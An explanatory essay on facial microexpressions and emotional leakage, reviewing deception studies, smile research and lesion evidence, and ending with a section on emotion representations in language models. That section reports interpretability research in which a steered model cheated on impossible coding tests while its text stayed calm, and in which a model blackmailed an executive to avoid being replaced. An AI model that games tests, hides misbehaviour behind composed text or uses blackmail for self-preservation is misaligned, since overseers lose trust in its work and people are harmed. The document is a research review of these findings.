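The psychotherapy researchers Haggard and Isaacs first described microexpressions in 1966, after running films of therapy sessions slowly and frame by frame. They saw that a patient's face sometimes changed from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames, or an eighth to a fifth of a second, which they had not been able to see at normal speed. Matsumoto and Hwang write that Ekman and Friesen then reported microexpressions in interviews with depressed inpatients, in *Nonverbal Behavior and Psychopathology* (1974).

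Popular books later described microexpressions as lasting between a twenty-fifth and a fifth of a second. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, point out that the early films ran at 24 frames a second and so were unlikely to capture anything as short as a twenty-fifth of a second. They also found no published study that had measured the durations of concealed expressions to establish the range.

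In another early test, student nurses described their feelings while watching films. Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, explain that the nurses watched a pleasant film in the honest condition. In the dishonest condition, they watched a film of amputations and burns and had to hide their distress while an interviewer asked whether they were telling the truth. The conditions therefore differed in the film and the questioning as well as honesty, yet untrained observers couldn't tell from the nurses' faces which condition they were seeing.

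Porter and Leanne ten Brinke ran a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Reading Between the Lies* (2008). They showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures. Participants responded to each picture either genuinely or deceptively, by faking an emotion, keeping a neutral face, or covering one emotion with the expression of another. The researchers then examined 697 expressions frame by frame, at 30 frames a second.

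They found microexpressions, defined by the traditional duration limits of 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, in 2% of the expressions. About 22% of participants produced at least one, and each appeared in only the upper or the lower face. The 2% includes both genuine and deceptive expressions, so we cannot tell from it how often concealment produced microexpressions.

At least once, every participant showed an emotion that didn't match the intended expression. Slips too long to meet the traditional definition of a microexpression were far more common than the fleeting ones that made leakage famous. Slips were also more frequent when people masked one emotion with another than when they responded genuinely.

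Some of those slips may have been clumsy acting, since a disgusted person who tries to look sad may pose sadness badly and produce something resembling fear. The case for leakage is stronger if the slips increase with the strength of the hidden emotion, and ten Brinke and colleagues report that people in a follow-up experiment had more trouble suppressing strong emotions than weak ones. According to Burgoon, this experiment covered 1,711 expressions, and a quarter of participants showed partial microexpressions but nobody showed a complete one.

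### Microexpressions in genuine displays

People shown pictures in a laboratory have little reason to lie well, so ten Brinke and Porter also studied televised pleas for the return of missing relatives. Courts later convicted about half of the speakers of killing the missing person. Burgoon reports six microexpressions among the deceptive pleaders and eight among the genuine ones. The same team compared accounts of genuine and faked remorse and found microexpressions in fewer than 20% of them, with no reliable difference between the two.

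A microexpression therefore isn't good evidence that someone is lying. This doesn't rule out leakage, because an honest person can also hide an emotion. A father making a truthful plea may be trying to hold back anger at the police. But no one measured what the speakers felt or what they were trying to hide, so the microexpressions can't be matched to hidden emotions in either group.

The longer expressions did differ. In an analysis of 78 pleas, deceptive speakers contracted the muscles associated with grief less often and showed more traces of a smile. Burgoon notes that these expressions lasted nearly a second or longer. The less frequent grief contractions fit Darwin's idea about failed simulation. The smiles could be leaked pleasure, but they could also be polite smiles from people who had no grief to displace them.

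Burgoon also describes an experiment by Hurley and Frank in which people were told not to move their eyebrows or smile during a mock interrogation. They couldn't suppress these movements completely. But people also raise their eyebrows to stress a word, so some of the movements they failed to suppress may have been conversational rather than emotional. In the same research, people who tried to suppress one facial movement also reduced their other expressions.

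Burgoon's preferred explanation of deceptive behaviour is the "rigidity effect", in which people who lie without preparation under pressure often become unusually still. In one experiment, software tracked expressions of disgust, fear, sadness and surprise while people answered questions, and guilty participants' expressions varied less than innocent participants' did. If emotion regularly escaped control, we might expect the guilty participants' expressions to vary more. But a face that is stiff on average can still briefly show a concealed emotion, and unusual stillness may itself be a deception clue.

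### The mock crime study

Matsumoto and Hwang thought earlier teams might have found few microexpressions because they counted only expressions that lasted no more than a fifth of a second. Ordinary, unconcealed expressions last at least half a second, so in their 2018 study they treated any expression up to that length as a possible microexpression.

The study had 77 participants, 41 European Americans and 36 Chinese immigrants. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to steal a $100 cheque or only to look at it. Before reaching the cheque, participants had to pass a checkpoint where a man in a security uniform questioned them for about two minutes. They could earn up to $80 extra by convincing the interviewers that they were honest. Those who failed had to stay another hour and fill in a long questionnaire. Two experienced coders, who didn't know who was lying, recorded expressions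 during the three questions that required the thieves to lie.

The table lists how many of the 40 liars and 36 truth-tellers in the analysis showed at least one negative emotion, such as fear or contempt.

| Length of expression | Liars (of 40) | Truth-tellers (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Up to 0.3 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 12 | 0 |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 19 | 3 |
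| 0.5 to 6 seconds | 33 | 14 |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 15 | 7 |

Almost no microexpressions appeared under the traditional definition, but under the wider one, nearly half the liars showed at least one, compared with about a twelfth of the truth-tellers. This is the best evidence here that very brief expressions accompany deception. However, the researchers combined several emotions because each was rare, and they call for a larger study with the analysis fixed in advance.

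Expressions lasting from half a second to six seconds also distinguished the groups, and did so slightly better. Most of that difference came from expressions shorter than one second, since longer ones did not distinguish the groups reliably. Matsumoto and Hwang suggest that the liars cut their negative expressions short because they were hiding them.

Another possibility is that the liars had more negative feelings to express. By the end of the session they reported more guilt, fear and embarrassment than at the start, while the truth-tellers reported less. These ratings cover the whole session, so they don't show exactly what anyone felt at the checkpoint. Weak feelings can also produce short expressions without any concealment, as Ekman and Friesen found for smiles. Matsumoto and Hwang had themselves suggested in 2011 that some microexpressions may reflect brief emotions that nobody is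 hiding.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to arouse the same emotion equally strongly in two groups and ask only one group to hide it. If microexpressions appeared mainly in the group hiding the emotion, concealment would be a likely cause, but the result would be compatible with either one pathway to the face or two.

Patterson and colleagues also doubt that a brief expression reveals a suppressed emotion, and interpret it instead as a conflict between intentions. For example, a parent scolding a child for raiding the cookie jar may glare to enforce the rule but smile briefly because the trick was clever. Film of the parent's face would fit both Ekman's interpretation, that amusement leaked out, and that of Patterson and colleagues, that the parent wanted to convey both disapproval and admiration.

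Training people to read microexpressions doesn't settle the question either. In Matsumoto and Hwang's 2011 study, employees of a Korean department store learned to name emotions in photographs shown for 67 milliseconds, and their accuracy rose from 47% to 65%. People can therefore learn to recognise very brief expressions, but a researcher had supplied the expressions in this study. In a separate paper from the same year as their model, Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) write that microexpressions are infrequent and that inferences from them easily lead to false alarms and misses.

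### Posed and spontaneous smiles

Researchers can also look for the emotional pathway in healthy people by comparing smiles of amusement with smiles made on request. If the two kinds of smile reach the face by different routes, they might differ in timing, symmetry or the muscles involved.

The best-known difference involves the muscle around the eye. In 1862 the French neurologist Duchenne described how smiles of enjoyment use this muscle as well as the one that raises the corners of the mouth. Researchers now call this combination a Duchenne smile, and many of them long thought it was almost impossible to fake. According to a Discover article about Ekman, no more than one in ten people can precisely control the outer part of the eye muscle.

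Patterson and colleagues reject this as a test of real feeling. They cite research in which people easily produced Duchenne smiles on request and often showed them in highly scripted social encounters. The eye muscle also contracted more as a smile became stronger, and in response to intense events, pleasant or not.

Both claims about control could be partly right. People may be unable to tighten the outer eye muscle by itself but still tighten it without trying when they smile broadly. A hearty laugh will then probably crinkle the eyes more than a small, polite smile just because it is bigger, so researchers have to compare smiles of the same size, as in the bedside test.

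If most people can pose a Duchenne smile, the voluntary pathway can evidently activate the eye muscle, at least as part of a larger movement. Emotion might still activate that muscle more readily, as the anatomy of the rostral cingulate area suggests, but that would be a difference in degree. Being able to pose a smile is also little evidence of whether people can hold one back.

Timing can also distinguish posed smiles from spontaneous ones. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side of a Posed Smile*, a motion-tracking study, found that the two unfold in reliably different ways, with the left corner of the mouth speeding up early in posed smiles. Matsumoto and Hwang quote Ekman and Friesen's finding that most felt smiles last between two-thirds of a second and four seconds, and that stronger feelings produce longer smiles. People who pose have to guess how long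 to hold the expression, and in 1969 Ekman and Friesen listed a smile that lasts too long among the signs of deception.

The evidence on symmetry is less consistent. Ekman and Matsumoto wrote in 2008 that involuntary expressions mostly activate both sides of the face, and the early movement of the left mouth corner fits the idea that posed expressions are more lopsided. But spontaneous smiles are often lopsided too, as most of the healthy participants' smiles were in the whistling study. The symmetry of a smile therefore can't show whether it is posed or spontaneous.

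### Why two kinds of smile could share a pathway

We would expect these differences if posed and spontaneous smiles had separate pathways, but they are weak evidence of this because the two smiles are also produced under different conditions. A person posing for a researcher, unlike someone laughing at a joke, waits for an instruction, tries to match an idea of what a smile looks like and holds the expression until told to stop. Different commands sent along the same pathway could easily produce movements with different speeds and durations.

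In handwriting, by comparison, someone forging a signature tends to write more slowly and hesitantly than the owner, and an expert may be able to tell the two apart. This difference is no reason to think that forgers use a different nerve pathway to move their hands, because it comes from copying a shape rather than repeating a practised movement.

Practice could help show why posed smiles differ from spontaneous ones. Over several weeks, people could watch their posed smiles on video and try to match the size, speed and symmetry of their spontaneous smiles. If nearly everyone succeeded, the original differences probably came from lack of skill. If a particular difference remained however long they practised, a limit on the voluntary pathway would become more plausible. Researchers would also have to check that nobody was recalling a funny story to bring on a spontaneous smile.

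## Whether leakage requires two pathways

The claim that two pathways explain leakage could mean that they are necessary for it, that they are sufficient for it, or only that they happen to produce it in people. Matsumoto and Hwang's tug of war is a claim about people, but readers can easily go further and treat a leaked smile as evidence of two pathways. That inference works only if two pathways are necessary for leakage.

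An invented example can refute a claim about every possible system. A system that leaks along a single pathway would show that leakage doesn't require two, and a system that has two pathways and doesn't leak would show that two aren't sufficient. Experiments are needed to find out how leakage works in people.

### The same flash from one route or two

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose something funny sends an emotional drive of 10 to the face, and a smile becomes visible when the signal reaching the muscles exceeds 2. The person is trying to keep a straight face, but the signal that restrains the smile arrives 100 milliseconds after the drive.

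In the two-route version, the restraining signal travels separately from the emotional signal and subtracts 9 from it at the facial nucleus, where the routes meet. In the one-route version, the signals for posed and emotional movements share a route, and restraint multiplies every signal on it by 0.1.

| Signal reaching the muscles | Two routes (subtract 9) | One route (multiply by 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
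| Drive of 10, first 100 ms | 10, visible | 10, visible |
| Drive of 10, afterwards | 1, hidden | 1, hidden |
| Drive of 30, first 100 ms | 30, visible | 30, visible |
| Drive of 30, afterwards | 21, obvious | 3, faint |

With a drive of 10, a fast camera would record the same tenth-of-a-second smile in either version, because the restraint is delayed in both. Leakage therefore doesn't require two pathways, and having two doesn't guarantee it. If the person sees the joke coming, so that the restraint arrives together with the drive, the signal in the two-route version never rises above 1 and nothing shows.

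Leakage of this kind needs two sources of commands, one that starts the expression and one that restrains it, but both can use the same route to the muscles.

With a drive of 30, both versions leak for as long as the joke lasts, which fits ten Brinke and colleagues' finding that people had more trouble suppressing strong emotions than weak ones. But each extra unit of drive adds a full unit to the leaked smile if restraint subtracts, and only a tenth of a unit if it multiplies. Researchers could look for this difference by showing people clips that range from mildly to extremely funny, asking them to hide their amusement during half the clips, and recording their cheek muscles with electrodes. Subtraction would lower the whole line on a graph of muscle activity against funniness, while multiplication would make the line less steep.

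Even a clean result would show only whether restraint subtracts a fixed amount from an expression or scales it down, not which pathways are involved. The brain could subtract a fixed amount within a single pathway before the signal leaves the cortex. A separate voluntary pathway could scale the expression down by making the cells of the facial nucleus less responsive. People may also try harder to restrain themselves when a clip is funnier, which would make subtraction look like scaling.

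The two versions differ more clearly in the effects of damage. If a stroke cuts the voluntary route in the two-route version, the person can't pose a smile, and the full emotional drive of 10 reaches the muscles unopposed. In the one-route version, damage to the route abolishes both posed and emotional movement. Some patients laugh evenly but can't bare their teeth evenly on request, which is good evidence that people have two routes, but it doesn't show that leakage requires both.

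### Control that is late, weak or busy elsewhere

Speech provides an everyday example of leakage through a single pathway. Someone who starts to call a new partner by a previous partner's name, and stops after the first syllable, has already revealed something. The wrong syllable and the right name are both ordinary speech, and the slip occurs because the speaker notices the mistake too late.

The limited-control account explains leakage on the face in the same way, as a movement that an emotion starts and the person controls imperfectly. If control comes late, the person should show a complete expression and then cut it short. Weak control should leave a faint expression that lasts as long as the emotion. If the person's attention is elsewhere, the leak should appear when they are distracted or in a part of the body they aren't watching.

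Ekman and Friesen's 1969 paper explains leakage mainly in terms of attention. They thought deception was hardest for someone who also had to read the other person, while the other person could concentrate on detecting the lie. Their example is a murderer testifying to his innocence, who has to keep up his performance while working out what the jury believes. At the other extreme is a student listening to a teacher explain that visiting relatives had kept him from reading the student's paper. The student had seen the teacher drunk at a jazz club that night, but can hide his amusement easily because the teacher is busy with his own lie and isn't looking for one. The defendant and the student have the same nerves to the face, but they differ in what is at stake, how much else they have to attend to, and how closely someone is watching.

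Ekman and Friesen extended their argument about neglected feet to the hands, since onlookers politely look away when someone rubs their nose or picks at an ear. They also described liars who control their face and words but forget the hand gestures that normally go with them, and so look unnatural. This is a deception clue rather than leakage, but it is hard to explain as an emotion escaping control, because the sign is a missing movement.

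This account needs few assumptions. People have limited attention and take time to react, which could explain why leaks are often brief and why they might appear in parts of the body they aren't monitoring. The macaque recordings, which show the same cortical areas active during threats and chewing, also make it more plausible that emotional and deliberate commands share much of their machinery.

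The weakness of this explanation is that it fits almost any leak, since an observer can always decide afterwards that control was late, too weak, or directed at something else. A fair test would keep the emotion constant and vary the attention available, for example by asking people to hide their amusement while remembering a long number. If they leaked more, restraint would appear to draw on a limited resource. But I expect a defender of two pathways would easily accept that result, since a voluntary pathway may also need attention to work well.

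### Watching for the thing to avoid

Daniel Wegner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that trying to control a thought or action can itself cause the attempt to fail. His theory, set out in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), has two processes. An effortful operating process searches for whatever fits the state the person wants, while a monitoring process, which takes very little effort, searches for signs of the unwanted state. When someone tries not to think about a white bear, the operating process searches for other things to think about, but the monitoring process keeps checking for thoughts of the bear, which keeps the idea close to mind. Under stress or distraction, the operating process fails first and the monitoring process continues, so the unwanted thought becomes more likely than if the person had never tried to suppress it.

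Wegner (2009), in *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing*, collected examples of errors people make while trying to avoid them. In a word-association task under time pressure, people blurted out a word more often when they were trying not to think of it than when they were concentrating on it. People who tried to stop a hand-held weight on a string from swinging in one direction often found it swinging that way, even more so when they counted backwards from 1,000 in threes. *The Putt and the Pendulum* adds that such errors were more evident when people could watch what they were doing, which fits the idea that monitoring causes them.

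The example closest to leakage comes from conversation. A speaker describes a triangle that the listener can also see, but only the speaker can see a second, larger triangle. Saying "triangle" would be enough, but speakers told to keep the larger one secret became more likely to say "small triangle", which implies that a larger one exists. Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, found that speakers gave away confidential information most often when they had both an instruction and a cash incentive to protect it.

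These speakers leaked a fact rather than an emotion, so they fit only Ekman and Friesen's wider use of the word "leakage." But they did give away something they were trying to hide, and they did it with a correctly chosen and correctly pronounced word. Nothing about the word "small" suggests that it reached the mouth by a separate involuntary route. Their behavior is better evidence than a toy model against the claim that leakage requires two pathways, because it occurred in real people.

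Ironic effects are less common than the examples suggest. Two earlier meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many experiments) found that people suppressing a thought had it less often than people concentrating on it. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) argued that those analyses had mixed people who were distracted by a mental load with people who were not. They pooled 31 studies and separated the two groups. During suppression, people had the thought more often than those concentrating on it only if they were also under a mental load. After suppression ended, the thought rebounded with or without a load. Wegner himself wrote that the effects are often small and that control usually succeeds. There is less evidence about movement. *A systematic review of ironic effects of motor task performance under pressure* (2023) identified 24 studies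 from 25 years.

The theory does extend to emotion. In an experiment from *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993), people remembered a happy or sad event while trying to improve or worsen their mood. They succeeded when they had nothing else to do, but when they also had to rehearse a nine-digit number, their reported mood moved in the opposite direction. Someone who tries to stop feeling amused in a tense meeting might therefore become more amused. In the toy model, this would raise the drive, and a large enough rise would overcome either kind of restraint.

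Applied to the face, ironic process theory predicts that distracted people who are trying to hide their amusement will smile more than equally distracted people who aren't trying to hide anything. Late or weak restraint can fail to reduce a smile, but it can't make the smile bigger, and competition between the voluntary and emotional pathways doesn't predict a bigger smile either. Wegner's review covers words, hand movements, gaze, mood and bodily arousal, but not facial expressions, so the prediction is an extrapolation. The theory also seems better suited to explaining a smile that keeps coming back, or that appears as soon as the person stops trying to hide it, than a single brief smile at the start of an emotion.

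### Smiles as signals to an audience

All these explanations can accept the premise Ekman defends in *Are facial expressions of emotion voluntary?*, that an emotion always sends impulses to the facial muscles, even if the person hides the expression. Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli, who co-wrote the example of the parent and the cookie jar, reject this premise. Their paper *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* describes facial displays as ways of changing what other people do. A smile invites someone to play or be friendly, and a scowl presses them to give in, but neither has to match a feeling. Crivelli and Fridlund call this the behavioural ecology view because it comes from biologists' accounts of how animals signal to one another.

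On Crivelli and Fridlund's view, there is nothing to leak, and a brief expression that looks leaked comes from conflicting intentions. For example, a boy trying not to laugh while a teacher tells off his friend wants both to look serious for the teacher and to share the joke with his friend, so he smiles for a moment. If they are right, his smile should depend heavily on whether the friend is there to see it.

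An experiment in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991) made this view hard to ignore. Sixty-four students watched about 13 minutes of video showing babies, playful animals and a comedy sketch, with electrodes over the muscles that raise the corners of the mouth. Fridlund told them that the electrodes on the face and head picked up brain waves, and added dummy electrodes to make this convincing. Sixteen students came alone and watched alone. The rest came with a friend and were split into three groups. One group watched alone, believing that the friend was taking psychological tests down the hall. Another watched alone, believing that the friend was watching the same video in another room. The third watched with the friend beside them.

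| Where the student believed the friend was | Left cheek (microvolts) | Right cheek (microvolts) | Reported happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 15 | 20 | 58 |
| Nearby, taking tests | 18 | 20 | 61 |
| Nearby, watching the same video | 27 | 26 | 54 |
| In the next seat | 27 | 27 | 65 |

Fridlund reported the muscle signals as logarithms, and the table converts them back. Students who thought a friend was watching the same video elsewhere smiled about as much as those who had a friend beside them, and clearly more than those who came alone. Yet they reported the lowest happiness of the four groups, though the differences in happiness could have been due to chance. Across all 64 students, happiness didn't reliably predict smiling. Fridlund then described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and to five graduate students who studied the face and emotion. Both groups expected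 smiling and happiness to rise together.

Crivelli and Fridlund also cite observations from outside the laboratory, such as bowlers who smiled when they turned to face their companions but not when they made a strike. In another experiment, people stepped out of a laboratory to find a bright green room where there had been a plain corridor. They looked more surprised if they were with a friend than if they were with a stranger or alone, but they didn't report feeling more surprised. They had almost no time to decide what to do with their faces, so company may affect an expression in advance, by setting how readily the face responds. A fast expression therefore isn't necessarily free of social influence.

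The 1991 experiment is strong evidence that even an imagined audience matters, but weaker evidence that emotion doesn't. Each student rated 13 minutes of feeling with one mark on a line, and students who felt equally happy may have marked different points. Such noise can easily hide a real connection between happiness and smiling. Fridlund also varied the audience but showed everyone the same cheerful video. *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State* (1994) describes an experiment that varied the audience, how well the viewer knew them, and the strength of the emotional material. All three factors affected how strongly people expressed themselves, and they interacted. Neither emotion nor social setting alone predicted the strength of expression.

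Ekman's side also replied that Fridlund hadn't separated two kinds of smile. *The Duchenne smile* reported that smiles involving the muscle around the eye occurred more during pleasant films than unpleasant ones and went with reports of enjoyment, while other smiles did not. Fridlund had recorded only the cheeks and brow, so he couldn't tell the two apart. Fridlund (2015), in *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later*, quotes Ekman and a colleague as writing that researchers should disregard studies that don't make this distinction. He answers that most of his students were alone when they smiled, which is when Ekman's theory expected faces to be most genuine, and that later studies found Duchenne smiles at least as sensitive to company as other smiles.

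Fridlund also quotes Ekman's 1997 concession that some people may follow display rules even when they are alone. Fridlund objects that Ekman gave no way to tell when someone alone is following a rule. The objection is fair, but it applies to Fridlund's theory too. Crivelli and Fridlund write that people are never alone psychologically, and anyone who smiles in an empty room may have been imagining company. The theory can be tested only when researchers control whom the person has in mind, as Fridlund did in 1991.

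None of these participants was trying to hide anything, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about leakage. Researchers could test the behavioural ecology view of leakage by asking people to hide their amusement from a stern examiner, with or without a friend in the room who shares the joke. If the same traces of amusement appeared either way, the amusement itself would probably be causing them. If they appeared mostly when the friend was there, that would strongly support the view that they are signals.

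Even then, the boy would have smiled while amused and trying to hide it, so his smile would still meet the definition of leakage used here. The dispute is about what caused the smile. The behavioural ecology view is also compatible with two pathways. Crivelli and Fridlund accept that some brain process leads from an event to a display, but say little about which one. One pathway might produce the serious face for the teacher and the other the grin for the friend. But then there would be no special reason to think that the spontaneous pathway reveals what the boy really feels.

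### Hands, feet and voice

People also look for leakage in hands, feet, posture and voice. If these leak without two pathways, two pathways can't be the general explanation. But Matsumoto and Wilson propose a model in which all four have two pathways, as the face does.

The case for separate pathways is strongest for the voice. People who can't speak after damage to both opercula may still laugh aloud, and damage to the periaqueductal grey makes people mute, so the brain has at least partly separate systems for words and for emotional sound. But the voice can also leak emotion without any competition between commands. Matsumoto and Wilson note that emotion changes breathing, blood flow, muscle tension and mucus secretion, all of which alter the sound. A frightened speaker could choose every word calmly and still sound hoarse because their throat is dry.

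Blushing is a simpler case of emotional leakage. It shows embarrassment through the blood vessels of the face, which people can't control directly. Only the involuntary pathway is involved, and the embarrassment leaks because the person can't oppose it.

The evidence for the hands and body is weaker. Matsumoto and Wilson cite studies in which structures beneath the cortex took part in hand movements and, for the trunk and legs, movement disorders in people with damage to those structures. These findings show that these structures help to move the body, which nobody disputes. The facial evidence is more specific, because one lesion removes posed smiles and another removes spontaneous ones. Equivalent evidence for the hand would be one patient who can't pick at a fingernail when asked but still does it when anxious, and another who shows the reverse.

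The hands also pose a problem for the idea that body parts leak emotion because the voluntary pathway to them is weak. According to Matsumoto and Wilson, the hands receive more signals from the motor strip than any other part of the body and are under the most learned control, with the face next and the trunk and legs far behind. If weak voluntary control caused leakage, the hands should leak less than the face. Ekman and Friesen predicted that they would leak more, because people pay less attention to their hands than to their faces.

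If every part of the body has dual control, as Matsumoto and Wilson believe, dual control can't by itself explain why some parts leak more than others. Another factor must be involved, and attention is the obvious candidate. However, the evidence that hands and feet leak more than the face is weak. Ekman and Friesen's comparison of head and body relied on very few interviews. They left out posture because they thought people could fake it easily, whereas Matsumoto and Wilson include it among the channels that emotion affects.

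### What patients could reveal

Two pathways could still explain much of the leakage people see on faces. The most direct test would be to have someone with only one working pathway try to hide an emotion.

If a man with volitional paresis on the left side of his face tries not to smile at something funny, he can oppose the smile only on the right, because a stroke has cut the voluntary route to the left. With the toy model's numbers, the right side of his mouth receives a signal of 1 and stays still, while the left receives the full 10. The left side, which he can't move on request, should therefore smile openly.

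This prediction assumes that the signal to restrain a smile travels down the voluntary pathway and meets the emotional signal at the facial nucleus. The brain might instead weaken the emotional signal near its source, before it reaches either side of the face. In that case both corners of his mouth should stay equally still, even though he can't move the left one on purpose. He would still have two pathways, but they would not be competing. Somewhat more leakage on the left would suggest that the brain restrains a smile both near the source of the emotional signal and at the facial nucleus.

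A woman with emotional paresis on the left who is hiding her amusement should leak it only on the right. This is a weaker test, because the left side of her face hardly moves even when she laughs openly and so has little to leak. A brief smile on the left would be surprising and more informative, because it would probably have used the voluntary route. That would count against the idea that leaked expressions come from the emotional pathway, and would fit Fridlund's suggestion that they are social signals.

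Several things could spoil the test. The weak side of the face sometimes moves more than the healthy side in an ordinary laugh, so researchers would need to compare how each side moves when the man hides his amusement and when he doesn't. The lips connect the two corners of the mouth, so if he presses them together on the right, he may mechanically hold the left side still. Electrodes on the muscles would help to detect this. He might also keep a straight face by thinking about something sad, which would reduce his amusement and provide no evidence about pathways. Asking him after each clip how funny it was would help identify some of these cases. Researchers would have to leave out patients with pseudobulbar affect.

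These patients are rare, but two or three would be enough to reveal a large difference between the sides of the face, because each patient serves as their own comparison. Each could watch 40 short clips, with an instruction to hide or show amusement chosen at random before each clip. People with Foix-Chavany-Marie syndrome would also be worth testing. They have lost deliberate control of both sides of the face, so if restraint depends on the voluntary pathway, they should be almost unable to keep a straight face except by looking away or thinking of something else.

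None of the case reports discussed above describes asking a patient to hide amusement, so these remain predictions. The bedside test already includes both an expressionless face and funny stories, so a doctor could run a first version of the experiment by telling one more story and asking the patient to keep a straight face throughout.

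## Whether language models have separate routes for emotion and display

Every signal to the muscles of expression passes through the facial nucleus. A language model has a similar bottleneck, because it computes each token from one final list of numbers. The model might produce emotional text and text in a requested tone through separate internal routes to that list, or through the same one. Researchers can remove part of a model, test it and put the part back, which makes this question easier for them to investigate than the equivalent question about the face is for neurologists.

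### What would count as two routes

An angry letter that a model writes at a user's request is the counterpart of a posed movement, while an angry reply to a user's insult, written without any instruction about tone, is the counterpart of a spontaneous one. To show a double dissociation, researchers would have to find one component whose removal abolishes only the requested anger and another whose removal abolishes only the spontaneous anger.

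| What researchers remove | Requested anger | Unprompted anger |
|---|---|---|
| A display route | Lost | Kept |
| An emotion route | Kept | Lost |
| A component that both use | Lost | Lost |

The emotion route and the display route must lead to the same kind of output. If an emotion changed which program a model wrote, while an instruction set the tone of its comments, they would be affecting different outputs. To matter for leakage, the display route should also be able to keep an emotion from showing.

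The emotion is harder to define. It must affect what the model writes or does, not just let the model recognise anger in a novel. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion and are caused by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. The paper doesn't claim that the model feels anything.

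Researchers can remove a component by setting its output to zero. They can also remove a single direction from the model's activity, which they call ablating it. If *h* is the activity at some point and *v* is a direction of length 1, then

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

has lost its component along *v* but is otherwise unchanged. Steering adds a multiple of the vector instead:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*,

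where α sets the strength and a negative α subtracts the vector.

### Why the design provides no split

The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a set of artificial neurons, which transforms the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer turns its input *x* into its output *x″* like this:

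*x′* = *x* + attention(*x*)

*x″* = *x′* + neurons(*x′*)

In a transformer language model, the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add their results to one running total, called the residual stream, and later layers can use anything that earlier layers have added. An instruction to write angrily and an insult both enter as tokens and go through the same layers. Nothing in this design resembles the separate routes through the pons for voluntary and emotional facial movements.

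Emotion doesn't seem to be confined to particular layers of the model either. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found that information about emotion in Llama 3.1 and two other model families was spread widely across neurons and layers. They compare this with constructionist theories in neuroscience, which hold that emotions arise from general-purpose processes rather than from a dedicated brain region for each emotion.

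Separate routes could still develop during training. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so some components might use one set of directions for emotion while others use another set for display. A base model learns from novels and conversations in which people hide their feelings, and it can predict their words better if it represents a character's feelings separately from what the character says. Post-training then rewards the same manner in all kinds of conversation.

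### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards. For anger, the emotion vector is

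*v*(anger) = average activity on anger stories − average activity across all the emotions.

Finally, they removed the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user's words were just as cheerful.

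The researchers tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model during seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. Steering against the "desperate" vector lowered the cheating rate to about 5%, and steering towards it raised the rate to about 70%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

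In another test, an earlier version of the model acted as a company's email assistant and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. They used the earlier version because the final one too often recognised that it was being tested. The table gives results for one version of the email scenario and for one programming task, adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The rates are for a steering strength of 0.05, or 5% of the typical size of the model's activity.

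| Steering | Test | Rate without steering | Rate with steering | Tone of the transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | Cheating | 30% | 100% | Composed |
| Away from "calm" | Cheating | 30% | 100% | Agitated, with outbursts in capitals |
| Towards "desperate" | Blackmail | 22% | 72% | Increasingly frantic |
| Away from "calm" | Blackmail | 22% | 66% | Panicked |

Steering the model towards desperation increased its cheating while its text stayed composed. The transcript reads like an ordinary account of a programmer looking for a faster method. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, makes the narrower claim that visible signs of emotion were absent "in some cases".

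This finding shows that a change inside a model can alter what the model does without altering how it sounds, but it doesn't show that a separate display route kept the text calm. In the blackmail test, the same vector made the reasoning frantic, so desperation can affect tone as well as behaviour. Notes between programming attempts are usually unemotional, and moderate steering may not be enough to make an emotional word the most likely next one. Sofroniew and colleagues report that visible signs of emotion generally increased with steering strength, a pattern that a single route with a threshold would also produce.

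### Looking for an emotion that lasts

Someone hiding their anger through a long meeting usually stays angry between remarks. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar lasting state in the model and did not find one. Their vectors track whichever emotion matters most for the next few words. If the model writes a story about a frightened child, the fear vector is active because of the child. They also did not find vectors reserved for the assistant. The model used one set for whoever was speaking, whether the user, the assistant or an invented character, and another set for the other person.

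They then trained a classifier to find an emotion that persists when nobody is expressing it. Each training text began by describing how a character felt. The character then expressed the feeling, hid it, talked about something neutral, told a story about a different emotion, or discussed someone else's feelings. The classifier had 15 emotions to choose from, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. It was right 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the character talked about something neutral.

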